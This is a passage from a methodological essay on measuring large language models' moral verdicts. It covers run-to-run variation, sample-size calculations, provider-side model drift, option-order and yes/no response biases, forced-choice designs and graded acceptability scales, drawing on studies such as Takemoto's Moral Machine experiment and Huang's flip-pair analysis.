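A tiny numerical difference changes which token is chosen only when two candidates are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Hard moral cases are more likely than easy ones to fall in that range. Longer replies add risk because one changed token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. When Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature 0 on college mathematics questions, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and identical text for none. They also found that models were less consistent when their replies were longer.

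Atil and colleagues got deterministic output from a small Llama model when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. Commercial providers have little reason to offer this because it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, where a single request for deterministic output cut the speed for all of them from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Anyone who uses temperature 0 on a hosted model should therefore still repeat the runs and report how often they disagree.

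### How many flips to expect when nothing has changed

Since runs will disagree, any count of flips needs a baseline from unchanged cases, and the size of that baseline depends on how the study counts them. Let *p* be the verdict rate on the unchanged case and *q* = *p*(1 − *p*). Assume the runs are independent and the rate is constant.

Two runs disagree with probability 2*q* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). This formula gave the 48 per cent for two runs of the first billing version, and it gives 32 per cent at *p* = 0.8.

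If each run independently gives "tell" with probability *p* and "don't tell" otherwise, the probability that three runs don't all agree is 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which simplifies to 3*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8, that is 48 per cent.

Some studies run the original case three times, take the majority verdict, and compare one new run with that majority. If each run returns "tell" with probability *p*, the majority is "tell" with probability *m* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The new run disagrees with the majority with probability *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*, which simplifies to *q*(1 + 4*q*), where *q* = *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 that is 26 per cent.

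| Verdict rate | Two runs disagree | Three runs do not all agree | New run differs from majority of three | Last column as a share of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 48% | 72% | 47% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 26% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 12% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.35 |

Dividing *q*(1 + 4*q*) by 3*q* gives (1 + 4*q*)/3, which lies between a third and two thirds because *q* lies between 0 and ¼. For example, if a model gives one verdict 80 per cent of the time in every case, with or without the hardship sentence, its verdicts would vary over three runs in 48 per cent of unchanged cases, but only 26 per cent of new verdicts would depart from the majority once the sentence was added. A study reporting these figures could seem to show that the sentence made the model steadier, even though it had no effect.

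No fixed factor converts the rate at which three runs disagree into the rate at which a new run differs from the majority, even on average. If half the cases are evenly split and the other half unanimous, three runs will disagree in 37.5 per cent of cases, and a new run will differ from the majority in 25 per cent. If every case instead gets its more common verdict in about 85 per cent of runs, three runs will still disagree in 37.5 per cent of cases, but a new run will differ from the majority in 19 per cent. The safe course is to compute the same measure from the same number of runs for changed and unchanged cases. This matters for any baseline built on three runs per case, such as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's.

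Baseline flip rates also differ greatly between models. Huang sent three models the same prompts twice, days or weeks apart, at temperature 1. The two answers disagreed in 1.2 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A flip rate of 10 per cent would therefore be far above the baseline for Sonnet 4.5 but below it for Luna. Luna's average stance on these dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its flips in one direction almost exactly offset its flips in the other.

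### How many runs a comparison needs

Verdict rates avoid the problem of null flips, but they take many runs. To detect a difference between two rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of runs per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]/(*p₁* − *p₂*)².

Detecting a move from 45 to 55 per cent requires 7.84 × 0.495/0.01, or about 390, runs per version. An experiment with 20 or 50 runs per version will usually miss a shift of that size.

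The number of runs needed depends heavily on the starting value of *d*. At temperature 1, raising *d* by 0.4 can move the verdict rate from 45 to 55 per cent. Lowering *d* by 0.4 from a starting value of 3 moves the rate only from 95.3 to 93.1 per cent, a change that takes about 1,800 runs per version to detect. A null result from a few hundred runs on a near-unanimous case is therefore very weak evidence that the consideration has no effect on the model's verdicts.

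Lowering the temperature can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the case is close to a tie, the answer is one word and the model allows the setting. At a temperature of 0.2, the same change in *d* moves the rate from 27 to 73 per cent, and about 15 runs per version would be enough. Users at temperature 1 would never see this 46-point shift, so the investigator should convert it back to *d* before comparing it with anything else.

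Reading the token probabilities directly would take even fewer requests, since a single request gives an estimate of *d*. OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't allow this, or a temperature setting, when they reason. Where providers do report token probabilities, the values also fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and received varying values. It treats each reported value as a sample from a distribution, so even this method needs repeated requests.

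### When the model changes during the experiment

All these calculations assume that the verdict rate stays the same while the investigator collects the runs. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, accidentally found a case where it didn't. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On 5 March 2026, the model answered "Yes" to pulling the lever in 30.3 per cent of 1,000 runs. On 14 March, with the same prompt, settings and dated model version, it answered "Yes" in 14 per cent of 100 runs. If the rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had found 41.5 per cent with that version and prompt.

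Rates were stable within each session, so no one could have detected the change from either day's data alone. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model. That is plausible because many of the replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, though the wording of the prompt also had a large effect on these replies. OpenAI returns a code with each reply that identifies its server configuration, but Himmelreich had not recorded it and so could not check.

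Huang documents a subtler case in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over seven weeks, under an unchanged model name and with reasoning off, a measure of how much answer order affected the model's answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. A second measure, of how much the answer depended on whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", was −0.273 both times. The halving rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts, so its size is uncertain. The model clearly changed in other ways. It began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care, and it stopped writing any reasoning at the low-effort setting, where it had previously averaged 279 characters.

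According to Huang, Anthropic promises in its documentation that a model's weights stay fixed under a given name, but says that the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the replies may change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that some providers can silently put a new version of a model under an old name.

Drift of this kind can ruin a comparison. Suppose the investigator runs the first billing version on Monday and the hardship version nine days later, and in between the provider makes a change that lowers every rate by 16 points. The first version gives 60 per cent and the second gives 59 instead of 75, so a real shift of 15 points disappears. If hardship had no effect, the same schedule would give 60 and 44 per cent, and with 100 runs per version the investigator would report a significant shift in the wrong direction. Extra runs on the same two days would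 only make the false result look more certain.

The remedy is to interleave the two versions by sending one run of each in random order, then another pair, and so on. If the 16-point drop comes halfway through, the first version averages 52 per cent and the second 67, so the shift is still 15 points. Random order is better than strict alternation because it also prevents either version from always running second, when the server has already stored the other's opening text.

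Interleaving protects the measured shift only against changes that affect both versions alike. If a new safety filter causes more refusals of the hardship version, or an update changes how much hardship affects the verdict, the average will combine results from two different systems. A simple check is to compare the shift in the early pairs with the shift in the late ones. Logging the date, full model name, any server code and the amount of reasoning with every run also helps. Huang recommends re-collecting part of the old data before combining data from different months, and reporting how far the results have moved.

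### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about which question to ask. For a claim about the advice managers will receive, the answer is the verdict rate at their settings, which a run at temperature 0 can at best approximate. If the claim is instead about the model's stance, the two sides make different predictions that an experiment could test.

Such an experiment needs a large set of moral cases and a model that accepts any temperature. The investigator first measures each verdict rate at temperature 1, then adds a fixed set of considerations and records which verdicts flip at temperature 0. If cases that began at 55 per cent flipped easily and those that began at 95 per cent flipped only under strong considerations, disagreement between runs would measure how close the model is to changing its verdict, and temperature 0 would discard that information. If the initial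 rates did not predict the flips, it would be fair to call the disagreement noise. Huang's finding that format effects fade as the model moves away from a tie points towards the first result, but it concerns only the form of the question.

Models that reason before giving a verdict need a different test. On an open-weight model, the investigator can save the reasoning from 100 runs of the billing case and draw the final verdict many times from each text. If verdicts vary between texts but hardly vary among draws from the same text, the investigator can compare the texts. Those that end in "tell" might focus on the client's trust, while the others focus on legal exposure. The 60–40 split would then reflect two lines of argument that the model produces about equally often, which matters in a study of moral reasons. If texts that raise the same considerations and give them the same weight still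 end in opposite verdicts, the split does not reflect a difference in reasons.

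## Does a forced choice reveal a stance or create one?

In the billing case, the model has so far answered either "tell" or "don't tell". A real chat assistant may instead write three careful paragraphs about honesty, contracts and lawyers without making a recommendation, which a forced choice doesn't allow. On the stance view, the model already leans one way and the format reveals it. Sceptics think the format often creates the verdict. A model that has to name an option may pick one because of its place in the list, its label or the word the model must answer with, or because no neutral answer is available.

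### Why investigators force a verdict

A hedged reply contains no verdict to count. If the billing model gives a verdict in only 30 of 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the 15-point shift rises from 6.5 points to about 12, and the experiment will usually fail to detect the shift. The hardship sentence may also change which runs end in a hedge, so the remaining runs may not be comparable across versions.

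Forcing a choice also makes it possible to compare models with people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the same questions, options and rating scales that people had answered in earlier studies. Models sometimes replied that, as AIs, they had no moral preferences, and a standard follow-up message then asked them to choose from the options. The paper acknowledges that the order and labels of the options can bias a model, but keeps the format used with people because a different one would have spoiled the comparison.

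*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) used forced choices on a much larger scale. Its task came from the Moral Machine, a survey of public opinion about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each scenario describes two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or pets die. A program varied the victims' number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car swerved. Takemoto gave 50,000 scenarios to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4.

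The measure of a preference was the *average marginal component effect*. For group size, it is roughly

P(spared, given that the group is larger) − P(spared, given that the group is smaller),

averaged over everything else that varied. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than the human ones, while PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group. These models are long out of date, but the measure is still in use: *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* applied it to later families, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

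Two details in Takemoto's results suggest that a forced verdict may not express much of a stance. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose a case in about 80 per cent of scenarios, but the 13-billion version almost never did, and Takemoto excluded it. When PaLM 2 had to explain why it saved the smaller group, it often falsely wrote that fewer people would die.

### Order and labels

Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama 2 and got almost the same preferences. When they changed the labels in the same 50,000 scenarios to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its measured preferences reversed almost entirely.

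A model that always answers "(B)" shouldn't appear to have any preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the data. Takemoto's program had spread the attributes unevenly between the labels. One label stood for saving the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always chose this label would spare the larger group 75 per cent of the time and the smaller group 25 per cent, an apparent preference of 50 points for saving more lives. If it always chose the other label, it would seem to prefer saving fewer lives just as strongly. The imbalance was worse for passengers and pedestrians, because the program never swapped their labels.

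This flaw explains the "(A)/(B)" result much better than it explains the original result. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53 per cent of its valid answers, and a uniform bias of that size would add only about 3 points to the preference about group size. The reversal was also found in just one small 2023 model. Still, it shows how an unbalanced design can make a tendency to answer "(B)" look like a list of moral values.

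Oh and Demberg then balanced the data and tested more models. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" in 99 per cent of scenarios, and most of its apparent preferences were close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, although many of these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. Even Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict across all 16 prompt formats in only 12.6 per cent of scenarios. That figure overstates the effect of format, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. Even if format had no effect, a model that gave its usual verdict in 95 per cent of runs would give the same verdict all 16 times in only 44 per cent of scenarios.

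Two of the rewordings help to separate the influence of order from that of labels. One swaps the labels but leaves the texts in place, so that the list starts with "Case 2". The other swaps the texts and leaves the labels. Mistral 7B changed its choice of outcome in 10 per cent of scenarios after the first swap and 78 per cent after the second. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a model that tended to choose by label would have changed its choice of outcome after both swaps, so the figures fit a model that tends to choose by position.

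The clearest evidence on whether forcing a choice creates a verdict comes from a prompt meant to prevent refusals. Llama 2 often began its refusals with "I cannot choose", so Oh and Demberg added an instruction never to start a response with "I". Under the "(A)/(B)" labels, every valid answer was then "(B)". The instruction produced verdicts where the model would otherwise have declined, but those verdicts contained no information about the case. Newer models may respond better to forced choices, but an investigator who sends a follow-up message after each refusal should at least reverse the options and check that the model still chooses the same action.

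Order matters in opinion surveys as well. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Either change often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The words "yes" and "no"

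Models can favor the word "yes" or "no" regardless of the dilemma, so yes-or-no questions are not necessarily simpler than lettered options. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In a second study, with 474 new participants, they reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. A third study used everyday conflicts based on posts from "Am I the Asshole?".

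The design has to separate two biases. A model asked "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" may say no because it favours doing nothing or because it favours the word "no". Asking "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" distinguishes them, since a model that favours inaction will now say yes. Cheung and colleagues found both biases. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in the Reddit cases, the gap between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

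Answering "no" twice can be consistent. Someone who thinks it would be fine either to skip a party or to go can answer "no" to both "Am I in the wrong for going?" and "Am I in the wrong if I don't go?". Some of the models' bias in the Reddit cases could reflect this kind of tolerance, but people answered the same questions and hardly showed the pattern, which counts against that explanation. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" is inconsistent, because one of the two must happen.

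A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to continue text, one further trained as a chatbot, and one further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". So the preference for "no" probably comes from what developers reward in a chatbot, and later models or those from other developers may prefer "no" less strongly or may prefer "yes".

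### A missing neutral option

Balancing the order and wording of the options doesn't help if a respondent's honest answer isn't among them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of lives in two countries, with no option to decline, and derived exchange rates from the choices. Khan and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States "significantly below Lives in China", and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues called such patterns "deeply ingrained biases".

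Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries in every possible pair and in both directions, three times each, at the temperature used in the original study. A ranking appeared on a four-point scale but disappeared on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, so they attribute the ranking to how the question was asked.

That conclusion is only partly right. The experiment ran each pair in both orders, which would have averaged out a simple preference for the first or second option. The ranking remained, so something about the countries themselves affected the forced answers. In a system that must send one rescue team to one of two places, this tendency will affect where the team goes, whatever the model would have answered if given a neutral option.

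The two studies also measured different things. Exchange rates come from choices between different numbers of lives, where someone who values all lives equally would save 11 people over 10 wherever they lived, rather than answer "no preference". If GPT-4o sometimes saved the 10, that would be evidence of unequal valuation that the five-point scale does not explain away. But "deeply ingrained" goes too far if the ranking disappears as soon as the model has a neutral option. A tendency that only breaks ties is much less alarming than one that leads the model to save fewer people.

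A forced choice can mismeasure the effect of a consideration that moves a model towards or away from a tie. Suppose that in the billing case the model would answer "either is acceptable" in 80 per cent of runs without the hardship sentence and in 20 per cent with it. That is a large change in the verdict, but a forced choice records only how the model breaks ties, so it could show a big shift, a small one or none.

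### Separating the pulls

In the most thorough attempt to measure these influences separately, Huang gave 20 dilemmas, most of them taken word for word from Cheung, Maier and Lieder, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Varying the reasoning settings produced 23 configurations, and the study totaled 1.35 million runs. In each dilemma, an action that serves the greater good conflicts with a moral rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary care.

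The basic unit is a *flip pair*, two prompts that differ in one word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the action and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it, and both demand a yes or a no. In the billing case, the action is telling the client. Let *p₊* be the rate of "tell" verdicts when "yes" means "tell", and *p₋* the rate of "tell" verdicts when "no" means "tell". Then

*z* = *p₊* + *p₋* − 1 measures the stance, and

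*b* = *p₊* − *p₋* measures the response bias.

Both *b* and *z* range from −1 to 1. A model that treats the two questions as opposites has *p₊* = *p₋*, so *b* is 0 and *z* depends only on how often the model favours telling.

Suppose the billing model approves of telling in 40 per cent of runs, and answers "no" to "Do you oppose telling?" in 90 per cent. Then *p₊* = 0.40, *p₋* = 0.90, *z* = +0.30 and *b* = −0.50. The average rate of "tell" across the two questions is (*z* + 1)/2, or 65 per cent. An investigator who used only the first question would report that the model usually decides against telling, while one who used only the second would report that it almost always decides in favour. The negative *b* shows that a strong bias towards answering "no" affects both results.

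This pull could come from the word "no" or from its position, because a prompt that ends "yes or no" puts "no" last. Huang therefore also reversed the order of the answers. Let *w* be the pull towards the word "yes" and *o* the pull towards whichever answer comes first. If the two pulls add, *b* = *w* + *o* when "yes" comes first and *b* = *w* − *o* when "no" comes first. If the billing model's *b* were −0.50 in the first order and −0.20 in the second, *w* would be −0.35 and *o* would be −0.15. The pull towards the word "no" would then be stronger than the pull towards the last answer.

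The word "yes" also means agreement with whatever the question proposes, so a preference for the word can be confused with a preference for agreeing. To separate the two, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The approve and oppose questions, the two assignments of letters and the two printed orders make eight prompts. Averaging over all eight in the right way cancels the effect of each letter and position and leaves the tendency to give the answer that *means* yes, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

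The table gives results for three models with reasoning switched off. Each position figure is the apparent bias minus the word figure.

| Model | Apparent bias with yes/no | Word | Position | Verdict attachment with A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

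An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time, averaged over "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". A respondent with no view could also say "no" to both, since not approving of something differs from opposing it. Huang gives good reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the result. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", the tendency almost vanished, although the questions still asked about approval and opposition. Sonnet 4.5 then favoured one of the letters, with a bias of about 0.40. GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, but showed hardly any bias towards "no".

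The exact size of Sonnet's bias is less certain. It often failed to give a plain yes or no, and it gave usable answers to all four prompts in only 43 per cent of the matched sets. Switching reasoning on moved its apparent bias by 0.70 towards zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its apparent bias of −0.08 would pass an ordinary check with flipped questions. But when letters stood for yes and no, it chose the one meaning yes in about 71 per cent of runs, averaged over both questions. Digits and plus and minus signs gave similar results. With more reasoning, verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, while the apparent bias stayed at about −0.08, so the usual check would have missed both the attachment and its decline. Huang interprets these results as evidence that the yes-or-no format conceals the attachment, but a tendency that arises only when symbols replace the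 words would produce the same figures.

Luna's result also depends on how the investigator reverses the question. Changing "approve" to "oppose" gave a verdict attachment of 0.42. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the alternative action, verdict attachment fell to 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. Neither version is a perfect logical opposite of the original. The figure of 0.42 therefore describes Luna's response to one pair of verbs, not a general habit of agreeing.

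After Huang corrected for multiple comparisons and ignored very small effects, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one bias. In the other three (the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort), no bias exceeded 0.06.

### When the consideration moves the bias

A response bias of constant size does limited damage to an experiment that measures how an added consideration shifts verdicts. If a pull towards "no" lowers the rate of "tell" by 20 points both with and without the hardship sentence, the bias cancels when the investigator subtracts one rate from the other. But if the added consideration changes the pull, the bias distorts the measured shift.

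| Billing case | "Tell" when asked "Do you approve of telling?" | "Tell" when asked "Do you oppose telling?" | *z* | *b* | Average rate of "tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hardship | 40% | 90% | +0.30 | −0.50 | 65% |
| With hardship | 55% | 75% | +0.30 | −0.20 | 65% |

An investigator who asks only whether the model approves of telling will find a shift of +15 points and report that hardship makes the model more willing to tell. One who asks only whether it opposes telling will find −15 points and report the reverse. The average rate across the two questions hasn't changed, so each question on its own creates a false appearance of sensitivity to hardship. The hardship sentence only made the model less likely to answer "no", perhaps because a flat "no" is a less likely continuation after a sentence about someone's suffering.

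Asking only one question can also hide a real shift. If hardship left the first rate at 40 per cent and raised the second from 90 to 100, the average would rise by 5 points. An investigator who asked only the first question would see no change.

The protection requires some extra programming but no extra runs. Suppose an investigator has 200 runs. Asking only the first question, with 100 runs per version, gives a shift with a standard error of about 7.0 points. Asking both questions, with 50 runs in each of the four cells, gives an average shift with a standard error of about 6.2 points, along with a value of *b* for each version.

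Flip pairs are usually enough to measure only the stance, because *z* cancels a pull towards "yes" or "no" whether it comes from the word, its position or its meaning. The longer crossed design is needed when the result has to predict the behaviour of a system that uses one fixed format, such as a content filter that prints "A" for allow and "B" for block. The cancellation in *z* assumes that the pull moves the two rates by equal and opposite amounts. The pull can't do this when either rate is already near 0 or 100 per cent, so a change in the pull can then affect *z*.

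Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so how often real considerations change *b* is an open question. An investigator can find out by taking an existing experiment that presents dilemmas with and without a consideration, adding a second question form, and comparing the shifts under the two forms.

### Telling the two apart

A single forced answer to a close dilemma is weak evidence of a model's stance. Verdicts balanced over several forms of the question are much better evidence, at least in recent models. As described earlier, Huang's balanced choices agreed well with ratings and free-text decisions, and models that had to decide in their own words committed to a choice 97.5 per cent of the time. The listed options are therefore unlikely to have created the decision in most of those dilemmas. These results don't settle whether forcing a choice creates a stance when the model would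 have chosen a neutral answer.

To test those cases, the investigator collects examples where the model answers "no preference" when it can, then adds a slight advantage to one side and, separately, to the other. If the model was indifferent, it should favor whichever side has the advantage when forced to choose, regardless of the labels, and should also stop choosing the neutral option when that option is available. In the comparison of countries, it should favor 11 lives over 10 whichever country has the 11. If the model still answers "no preference" with 1,000 lives against 10, the neutral answer was a refusal to rank rather than a tie. If the model keeps favoring the same country when forced to choose, despite a clear difference in numbers, the forced choice has revealed a tendency strong enough to outweigh that difference.

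Where the model does lean, the investigator can vary the strength of a reason and look for the point at which the verdict changes. In the billing case, the investigator could raise the overcharge in steps from $50 to $50,000 and find the sum at which the average rate of "tell" passes 50 per cent, first with flip pairs, then with letters, then with a new set of labels. If the switch comes at about $2,000 in all three, the forced choices would be measuring something about how the model treats the case. If it comes at $200 with one set of labels and $20,000 with another, even after balancing, or if larger sums sometimes make the model less likely to choose "tell", the sceptics would be right about this model and this case.

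## Do graded answers show shifts that yes-or-no answers hide?

Raising the overcharge until the verdict changes works only if some amount changes it. If the billing model answers "tell" in 99 per cent of runs at both $50 and $50,000, the investigator can't say whether the amount made no difference or the rate was already too close to 100 per cent to rise much. A graded response might distinguish these explanations. The investigator asks the model to rate how acceptable it would be to tell the client, from 0 to 100, and checks whether the rating rises with the amount. The dispute is over whether that rating is a finer measure of the same stance or a separate response with its own distortions.

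### Saturation

Adding 1 to *d*, the log-odds of a one-word verdict at temperature 1, always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises a verdict rate of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a rate of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. A rate close to 0 or 100 per cent is *saturated*, and even a large change in the log-odds barely moves it.

| Rate before | Rate after adding 1 to the log-odds | Shift (points) | Majority verdict flips? |
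|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 8 | No |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | No |
| 45% | 69% | 24 | Yes |
| 80% | 92% | 12 | No |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | No |

If a consideration adds 1 to the log-odds of two models, one at 50 per cent and one at 95, the model at 50 looks more than seven times as sensitive when the shift is measured in percentage points. Counting flips is more misleading still, because only one row of the table flips, although the case that starts at 20 per cent shifts nearly as far in percentage points. The direction of the shift also matters. Lowering *d* by 1 reduces a 95 per cent rate by 7.5 points, so a reason against a firm verdict is easier to detect than a reason for it.

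Converting the rates to log-odds makes the two models comparable but doesn't recover the lost precision. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the change in log-odds is about 0.3 for the move from 50 to 73 per cent. For the move from 95 to 98 per cent it is about 0.9, almost as large as the change itself. Detecting the first move with 80 per cent power takes about 66 runs per version, and detecting the second takes about 540. If every run gives the same verdict, the estimated log-odds are infinite and the calculation fails.

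Percentage points are still the right unit for a claim about the effect on users. If hardship moves the rate from 95 to 98 per cent, it changes the advice for about 3 managers in 100, however much the log-odds change. Log-odds are better for a claim about how much weight a consideration carries, provided that equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal weight.

### The choice of cases can decide the result

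A consideration that adds 1 to the log-odds of a verdict raises its probability by 20 to 24 percentage points in cases that start between 40 and 60 per cent, but by less than 2 points in cases that start at 97 per cent. The same model will therefore appear sensitive if an investigator selects only close cases and rigid if the investigator selects only clear ones.

Sauter and Schirmer used only the ambiguous half of MoralChoice. Those dilemmas are ambiguous to people but not necessarily close calls for a model, and the newer models' verdict rates on them cluster near 0 and 100 per cent. The study found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are less sensitive to added considerations than older ones, but the models from these two companies were also the most decisive. A consideration of the same weight changes a verdict rate less when the rate is already near 0 or 100 per cent, so saturation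 could explain at least part of the decline in sensitivity even if the considerations carry as much weight as before.

Sauter and Schirmer offer evidence that sensitivity is independent of the starting preference. They plotted each model's average rate of rule-breaking with the consideration against its average rate without it. The slopes for the three kinds of consideration were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, none of them significantly different from 1, so models with low averages shifted about as much as models with high ones. But the test has to be done dilemma by dilemma, because an average over dilemmas can hide saturation. A model at 30 per cent on every dilemma can have the same average as one at 99 per cent on some and 1 per cent on the rest. Adding 1 to the log-odds on every dilemma raises the first model's average by 24 points and the second's by about 1.4.

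Choosing close cases from a pilot can also create a false shift. If most cases have true rates near 0 or 100 per cent, some of those that came out near 50 in 20 pilot runs did so by luck. Their rates will move away from 50 in the next batch even if the investigator adds nothing, so the pilot runs shouldn't double as the baseline.

### Huang's graded scale

Huang built a graded measure to get around the yes-or-no format. Models rated the two courses of action in each dilemma separately, under 24 conditions. These cross two ranges (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings (how acceptable the course is, how right it is, and whether one should take it), two directions (the high number means acceptable or unacceptable) and the two courses. With ratings rescaled so that 0 is totally unacceptable and 1 totally acceptable, the stance is

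*θ* = average acceptability of the action − average acceptability of the alternative,

which runs from −1 to 1. If the billing model rates telling at 0.80 and keeping quiet at 0.30, *θ* is 0.50. If the hardship sentence changes the ratings to 0.85 and 0.15, *θ* rises to 0.70, and the investigator can see this shift of 0.20 even if nearly every run already said "tell".

Taking the difference prevents a model that rates everything generously from appearing to favour the action. But a model that rates both courses as fine gets the same *θ* of zero as a model that rates both as wrong, so a study of moral verdicts should also report the two ratings.

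The stance varied across equivalent forms of the question. After Huang removed sampling variation, its typical spread was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, whereas biases in the yes-or-no answers reached 0.9 on a scale of the same length. Differences between forms accounted for about nine-tenths of the raw spread, and 40 per cent of repeated rating questions got the same number every time. Adding forms therefore helps much more than repeating one.

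A spread of 0.10 to 0.21 is still large compared with a shift of 0.20. The investigator therefore has to use the same forms for both versions of the case, so that a form that always produces high ratings raises both equally.

### What a small bias can mean

Huang then used *θ* to interpret the yes-or-no answers. For *p₊* and *p₋*, the two rates in a flip pair, the model is

*p₊* = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*) and *p₋* = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

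The parameter *m*, or *susceptibility*, is how far the form of the question moves the verdict, in units of stance. The parameter *s* measures *decisiveness* as the width of the transition from one verdict to the other, so a smaller *s* means a more abrupt switch. Three invented cases show why the bias *b* = *p₊* − *p₋* is hard to interpret on its own.

| Case | *θ* | *m* | *s* | *p₊* | *p₋* | *b* |
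|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible model, at a tie | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 |
| Susceptible model, firm verdict | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Barely susceptible model, at a tie | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |

The last two biases are almost the same, but the susceptibilities differ tenfold. Among models with an average bias near zero, Huang distinguishes three situations:

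- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning appears robust. It was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where any susceptibility should show, and its estimated *m* was −0.03.
- Saturation masks the susceptibility of Gemini 3 Flash. Only three dilemmas were near its tie, and the fit suggests large pulls towards the word "no" and towards the first option, which work against each other.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning is unresolved. With *s* at 0.03, its verdicts switch so abruptly that these dilemmas can't pin down *m*.

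Even for GPT-5.4 mini, "robust" slightly overstates the evidence. The confidence interval for *m* runs from −0.12 to 0.09, and Huang acknowledges in the supplement that failing to detect a bias does not show there is none. The Gemini diagnosis depends heavily on three dilemmas. Ranking all the models by *m* gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by simple average bias, so the fit is useful mainly when that average is close to zero.

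It also changes how to interpret an improvement. Switching reasoning on cut Claude Haiku 4.5's susceptibility by 59 per cent, but *s* also fell, and the size of *m*/*s* rose from 1.11 to 1.21. At an exact tie, these ratios imply biases of 0.50 and 0.54. With reasoning on, the form of the question seems to affect a narrower range of dilemmas, but its effect on the closest ones is no weaker.

Under the same formula, a moral consideration such as hardship that moves the stance by *c* changes the log-odds by *c*/*s*. A shift of 0.20 in stance adds 1 to the log-odds of a model with *s* = 0.20, but only 0.25 if *s* = 0.80. Even changes in log-odds are therefore not directly comparable between models with different *s*. Because Huang's dilemmas were fixed, nobody knows yet whether ratings and verdicts respond to a new consideration as the formula predicts.

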